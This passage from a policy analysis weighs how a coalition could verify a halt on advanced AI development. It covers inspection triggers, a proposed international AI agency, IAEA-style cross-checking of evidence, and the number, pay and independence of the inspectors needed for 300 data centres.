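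The automatic trigger is the most useful idea for a coalition of friends, because it would start an inspection without anyone ordering it or any government accusing another. The members would still argue about how sensitive to make it. With 300 data centres, one false alarm per site every four years would produce 75 unnecessary visits a year, and one per site every year would produce 300. Members that disliked inspections could press for a setting so high that the trigger almost never went off, which would have the same effect as leniency. The researchers say the calibration remains to be worked out. A coalition could give that job to technical staff and let the outside auditor test the setting with staged violations. Someone would still have to decide what a visit had proved.

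Belfield's International AI Agency would be a kind of common inspectorate. It would set standards, monitor companies and their data centres, and spread the benefits of AI. Belfield thinks it would probably consist of American allies and not include China, which objects to the American-led controls on chip exports. Only countries that the agency had found compliant could import the most advanced chips.

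The agency would have no auditor that China trusted, so reports that found no violations would persuade members more than outsiders. The threat to withhold chips might frighten a small importer, but it would have less force against the United States, which designs most of the chips itself. Belfield wants the agency to make advanced AI development safe, not to stop it. In a halt, members would have less use for the newest chips, and every new delivery would shorten the time a cheater needed.

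Belfield's timetable would also need to change, because a halt would need inspectors inside data centres near the beginning. It puts visits in the last of five phases, after governments have tested models, agreed on standards and tried remote monitoring. Even then, inspectors would look only at the largest clusters, and perhaps only at randomly chosen racks, to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring features. That caution is understandable, because inspections have been hard to agree on before. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets, and the IAEA took about 13 years to agree on its model for full inspections.

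*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) focuses more on how the organisation would reach conclusions than on its form. Roughly once a year, IAEA analysts evaluate each country by comparing three kinds of information: what the country reports, what inspectors find, and everything else, including news, scientific papers and information from other governments. Krawec examined 24 of the agency's tools and asked which could work for AI.

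Comparing the streams of evidence would be a good defence against a lenient inspector. Suppose an inspector from a friendly state found 900 chips where the register listed 1,000, but reported 1,000. If the analysts also had records of a resale, or of the site's power use falling by a tenth, the report would look wrong. To hide the shortfall, the inspector's government would have to suppress several kinds of evidence, some of which it didn't control. This works only if the analysts are not from the inspector's country and can see the raw records.

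Krawec thinks a public database of news, patents, shipping data and research papers would be the easiest tool to create, since independent researchers could build one without anyone's permission. The IAEA's version gathers new items twice a day, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day checking them. Krawec rates compulsory hardware inventories as much less feasible because no central body exists to demand them. A halt coalition would create such a body. Coalition members could start the public database before they finished negotiating.

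### Inspectors for 300 data centres

A coalition that inspected 300 data centres at ABACC's rates might need roughly 2,260 person-days of on-site work a year. ABACC carried out 119 inspections for 75 facilities in 2025, or about 1.6 for each. At that rate, 300 data centres would need about 476 inspections a year. In 1995, ABACC's inspectors spent 683 person-days on site over 144 inspections, an average of 4.7 person-days per inspection.

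Preparation, travel and reports would more than double that. At ABACC's 1995 rate, the total would be about 4,920 person-days, which would take about 25 full-time inspectors working 200 days a year each. Euratom's ratio of one inspector for every five sites would give 60. Either number is realistic, since the world's chemical weapons inspectorate has about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues.

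American end-use checks take far fewer people. According to the findings in a 2025 U.S. House bill, there were 11 export control officers abroad, and the bureau's officers made more than 1,400 checks in the previous fiscal year. At that pace, about 127 checks per officer, four officers could make all 476 visits, but they would have time for little more than confirming that the chips were there. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted 585 funded positions at the bureau in fiscal 2024, so each officer in the field also depends on many people at home.

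Data centres could take less work to inspect than nuclear plants in some ways. Inspectors can check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips instead of weighing powders and sending samples to a laboratory. Analysts can review many of the records remotely.

But 1.6 visits a year would catch very little by themselves, since a site with 10,000 chips could finish a banned run in about a day. The visits would mainly check that the cameras, meters and network taps were recording accurately, and somebody would have to monitor their data all year. The coalition might also want inspectors living near its largest sites. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five staff, so covering the 30 largest data centres would take 150 people, several times the number needed for the visits.

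Inspectors would also have to repeat failed visits. Of 676 American checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023, 94 ended as unverified (Commerce Department Office of Inspector General). If the same share of the coalition's visits failed, inspectors would have to repeat about 66 a year. Visits to declared data centres should fail less often, because the American officers were often looking for small trading companies that might not exist. Challenge inspections could add as many as 200 visits a year in a coalition of ten, under the MIRI draft's limit of 20 a year in each country.

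If a coalition of Europe and the United States assigned its 25 inspectors in proportion to compute and barred them from inspecting their own countries, about 23 of them would have to be Europeans.

### Paying people who could earn far more

International weapons inspectors earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. They expect this pay gap to make AI inspectors harder to hire than nuclear or chemical inspectors, for whom fewer private companies compete.

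The coalition could afford to close much of the gap. Paying all 25 inspectors $1 million each would cost $25 million a year, while the chips at a single site with 10,000 H100s cost more than $300 million at the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16. Most inspectors wouldn't need such high salaries. Technicians can count chips and check seals, and only a few people would have to judge whether code was covertly training a model. A halt would also put some of the best-qualified engineers out of work, which would make them easier to recruit.

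Governments may still refuse to pay an inspector several times as much as a minister. They could instead borrow engineers who stay on company salaries, but those inspectors would then depend on the industry they were checking. Staff turnover is a related problem. The chemical weapons inspectorate limits its staff to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say it already loses expertise as a result. Some turnover would be useful, though, because AI changes so quickly that an inspector who left the industry seven years ago might not recognise current methods.

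Inspectors who expect to need another job have a reason, unrelated to alliances, to be lenient with possible employers. Cross-inspection would not prevent this, because an inspector from another country might also hope to work for the company. The coalition could bar inspectors from working for any company they had inspected until perhaps two years after they leave the inspectorate. It would probably have to pay them during that time, or the best candidates would not apply.
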